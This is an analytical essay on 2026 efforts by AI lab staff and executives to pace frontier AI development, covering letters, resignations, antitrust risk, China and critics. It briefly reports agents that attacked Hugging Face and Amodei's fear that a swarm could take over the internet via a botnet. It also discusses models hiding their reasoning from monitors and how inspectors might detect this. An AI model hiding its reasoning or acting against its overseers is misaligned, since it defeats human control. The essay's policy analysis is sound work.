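These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's staff counts rely on people's own profiles, so they can include contractors and people who have left without updating their profiles. Other estimates put OpenAI's staff at about 4,500. If that is right, nearly 8% of them signed, and OpenAI's share was much closer to Anthropic's than the table suggests. Some of Google's signatories worked outside DeepMind, such as in its cloud division, but Google's percentage seems to be based on DeepMind's staff alone. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's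 name, which could pick up a few stray mentions.

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Many of them may have shared the letter's view but never seen it, or not wanted to take a public position. The list does show that people at all the largest labs wanted to prepare for a slowdown, and each of those people could now see that.

The signers were unusually senior for a staff letter. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Fortune (2026) also noted Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought the one conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's AI company (reported as both xAI and SpaceXAI), which a joint limit would also need to include.

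Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

### What it cost the executives to sign

The executives' signatures were not a concession that staff had forced from an unwilling management, at least at OpenAI. The day after the petition was published, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, Axios reported. He had also already discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

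Agreeing to the request also cost the companies very little, because it was addressed to the government, set no date and left every product on schedule. A company that endorsed it lost nothing if the government ignored it. The profit forgone by agreeing, F in the earlier inequality, was therefore close to zero.

Senior support also changes what the other signatures mean. An employee at Anthropic had little to fear from signing a statement that her chief executive had signed, and might even have hoped to please him. But nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signatories stayed anonymous, so some evidently still saw a risk.

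The endorsements may prove useful later, because a manager who has publicly agreed that the industry may need to slow down will find it awkward to call an employee alarmist for asking when. The letter also gave staff at different labs a shared vocabulary and a list of colleagues who might help. A request that bound the signatories' own companies would have been a better test of staff influence. For example, it could have required each company to let inspectors measure its training runs as soon as two rivals agreed to do the same, though no one knows how many of the executives would have signed it.

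### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on 8 September, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got more attention than the letter had. The Hindustan Times reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, published days earlier, had shocked him. In an interview reprinted by The Irish Times, he called the decision "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until something snapped.

Before Coxon spoke, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met after the July breach to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was building AI too fast. Coxon made it easier to say this in public. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Both had signed the July letter, which used much milder language.

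Six of the dozen employees who spoke to the newspaper described the appeals to executives for a pause. These appeals went well beyond the letter, which requested the means to slow down. The employees talked about private dinners, encrypted chats and office channels, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was an attempt to make this more durable. It began as an informal side project and aimed to create "stronger safeguards" and help workers together "hold a company to its safety commitments". A group that spans several labs could tell employees at each company how many of their counterparts would act if management broke a joint limit, which no single lab's staff can do. The coalition has not published a membership figure, so managers cannot judge how serious such a threat would be.

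Altman told his staff that OpenAI would slow down if rival labs did too. He said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. The offer was sincere only if OpenAI was in something like a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to slow down if the others do, and his staff had no way of knowing whether it was.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

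Amodei published his essay of that name on 12 September, four days after the resignation. He argued that the industry had to increase models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of models might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

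Amodei writes in the essay that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models could not yet act on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. By 2026, he thought, they could learn a great deal, and if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

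His plan had three steps, which he did not think had to come strictly in order:

1. Each lab admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. That step requires the least sacrifice and makes the others more plausible, since labs that can't check on one another are unlikely to keep to a limit for long.

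Altman matched that commitment, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction. Musk posted "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

It's unclear how much credit Amodei's staff can take for this. He had signed the July letter and borrowed its vocabulary, and the essay linked to it. He mentioned grappling with the risks alongside his employees, but both of his stated reasons for changing course were about the technology. He may well have started writing before Coxon resigned. The public alarm over the resignation probably gave him a good moment to publish and made it harder for his competitors to say nothing.

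### An agreement to keep reasoning readable

A limit on pace is hard to define because it needs a baseline. Before OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni promoted a more precise proposal inside the company. Under that proposal, labs would not adopt designs that stop people from seeing a model's chain of thought, the written steps in which it works through a problem.

Researchers at competing companies already agreed on much of this. In 2025 Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had not yet joined OpenAI, co-led a paper arguing that the chain of thought gave people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and was worth preserving. Their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They worried that companies would make models much better at "thinking inside their heads", as Balesni put it to the Wall Street Journal.

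As in the two-company example, a lab that gives up an efficient design may lose customers to one that adopts it. But if every lab adopts it, none gains much and all lose a way to catch a misbehaving model. Pachocki worried publicly about setting off this race, although he called the reporting that OpenAI had already adopted such a technique "confused".

Checking such an agreement would be awkward because an inspector would have to know how each model works internally, and labs guard that information more closely than almost anything else. Even METR's broad access at Anthropic excludes model architectures, because the company considers them too likely to leak.

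Inspectors might be able to partly check compliance by testing finished models. They could give each model hard problems and have it write only the answer. If scores rose sharply from one generation to the next, the newer model would probably be doing more reasoning without writing it down. This would not show which design the lab had used, but it would give rivals a reason to ask. The labs would also have to agree on how much hidden reasoning to allow, since every model does some. No lab is known to have signed an agreement of this kind.

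### Antitrust law

An agreement among AI labs to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and American courts treat a deal among competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A lab that defended a slowdown agreement as a safety measure would be making a similar argument.

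Within a week of Amodei's essay, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, claiming that an agreed slowdown would reduce what subscribers get for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other subscribers. The complaint, filed on 18 September, relies mainly on the executives' public replies to Amodei, but it also cites the July letter as a sign that coordination had begun months earlier.

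The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. This is almost perverse for employees, because a lab can lawfully slow down alone, but doing so would hurt its business much more than a joint slowdown, which might be a conspiracy.

The lawsuit has an obvious weakness, because public statements of similar opinions are usually not enough to prove an agreement. But two executives made statements that help the plaintiffs. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint quotes Amodei writing that labs would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one.

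Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. Courts are more tolerant when competitors set technical safety standards together, so an agreement on which tests a model must pass is less risky than an agreement to release fewer models. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has also protected competitors who jointly lobby the government, even for a law that would reduce competition. This is an advantage of the July letter's form, since its only request was to the US government. By 3 November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) had published legal advice on the subject in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

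Amodei wrote that the government should at least enable the labs' discussions, even if it did not join them. An antitrust waiver could be quite narrow. For instance, it could allow labs to share test results and agree on minimum safeguards but not to discuss prices.

### China and the White House

Even if the American labs agreed to slow down, they would still have Chinese competitors, some of which have produced strong models. Suppose the American labs are nine months ahead and work at half speed for a year while Chinese labs carry on as before. The American labs would lose six months of their lead. They would lose less if Chinese progress partly depends on American models. Willison notes that Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A lab that relies on distillation would have less to copy if the leading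 labs slowed down.

Opinions differ on how much of its lead the United States can safely lose. Amodei wants to combine talks with China with limits on exports of advanced chips, so that the US loses less of its lead by slowing down. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the US has other ways to slow China down. The official Chinese reaction was hostile. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep an American monopoly.

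President Trump also rejected a slowdown, Alberto reports, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This seriously weakened the strategy behind the July letter, whose only request was addressed to his government. Some members of Congress were more receptive. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, both called for investigations after Coxon's resignation, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

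The White House took one step towards international cooperation in September, when it moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. It would not limit how fast anyone builds AI, though officials who use it may learn something about whether they can trust the other side.

### Share listings

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and OpenAI is planning to follow. A listed company that slows down alone has to explain to its shareholders why a competitor is growing faster. Anthropic's prospectus therefore warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches noticed. That warning may help employees, because shareholders who bought after reading it will find it harder to claim that the company misled them if it later slows down.

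Stock market listings could also make managers more interested in a joint limit, because if every major lab slowed down, investors would have no faster rival to compare a lab with. But a limit would still reduce the revenue that investors expected from the industry, so a lab with a high share price would have a lot to lose even if its competitors kept to it.

### The case against a slowdown

The most common objection is that a joint limit would protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. He does not want the industry to police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new companies could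 not afford to comply with rules that Anthropic can. It also says that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR takes no money from AI companies, but a rival lab could reasonably ask for an inspector with fewer connections to Anthropic.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the same argument about costs. In a post quoted by Ya Libnan, he says that a big lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but that the many businesses building small custom models cannot.

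A law could exempt small models by applying only above a certain level of computing power or capability, which would answer much of Sacks's objection. The exemption would not help a new company that hoped to reach the frontier. Safety advocates also worry about some smaller models, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The critics are right that a limit tends to keep the leading companies ahead, whatever its supporters intend. Whether a limit is still worth it depends on how dangerous one thinks the race is.

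Two of the industry's most powerful executives had argued for openness before anyone proposed pacing. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that AI would be safer if companies released their models openly, because more people could examine them and no small group of firms would control the technology. He doubted that secrecy would keep models from foreign spies for long, so he thought closing them would mostly put America and its allies at a disadvantage. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI. He thought companies should develop it in the open, as medical researchers do, instead of working in secret and asking the public to trust them.

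Both men have a commercial interest, since Meta was behind the leading labs and Nvidia sells more chips when companies race. Their argument about concentrated power is still serious. It is less convincing about loss of control, because a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter.

Other critics think pacing is far too timid. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared Amodei's September proposal to driving towards a cliff in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50.

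### What the labs had agreed by December

By early December 2026 the labs had agreed on some outside scrutiny but not on any limit to their pace. They had signed the voluntary White House accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI had let in outside evaluators and paused some training, each setting its own terms.

On 30 November several lab leaders asked for more, within hours of one another. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Each lab would have to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Hassabis supported a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. It would also make every lab wait 60 to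 90 days before using a new model to develop the next.

Anthropic's own rule requires a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that the wait may grow longer over time. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, 14 days would be about 15% of the interval, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches the most dangerous level. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days.

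The 14 days roughly indicate what Anthropic is prepared to do alone, and the 60 days what it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," but Congress had not passed such a law eleven weeks after his first essay.
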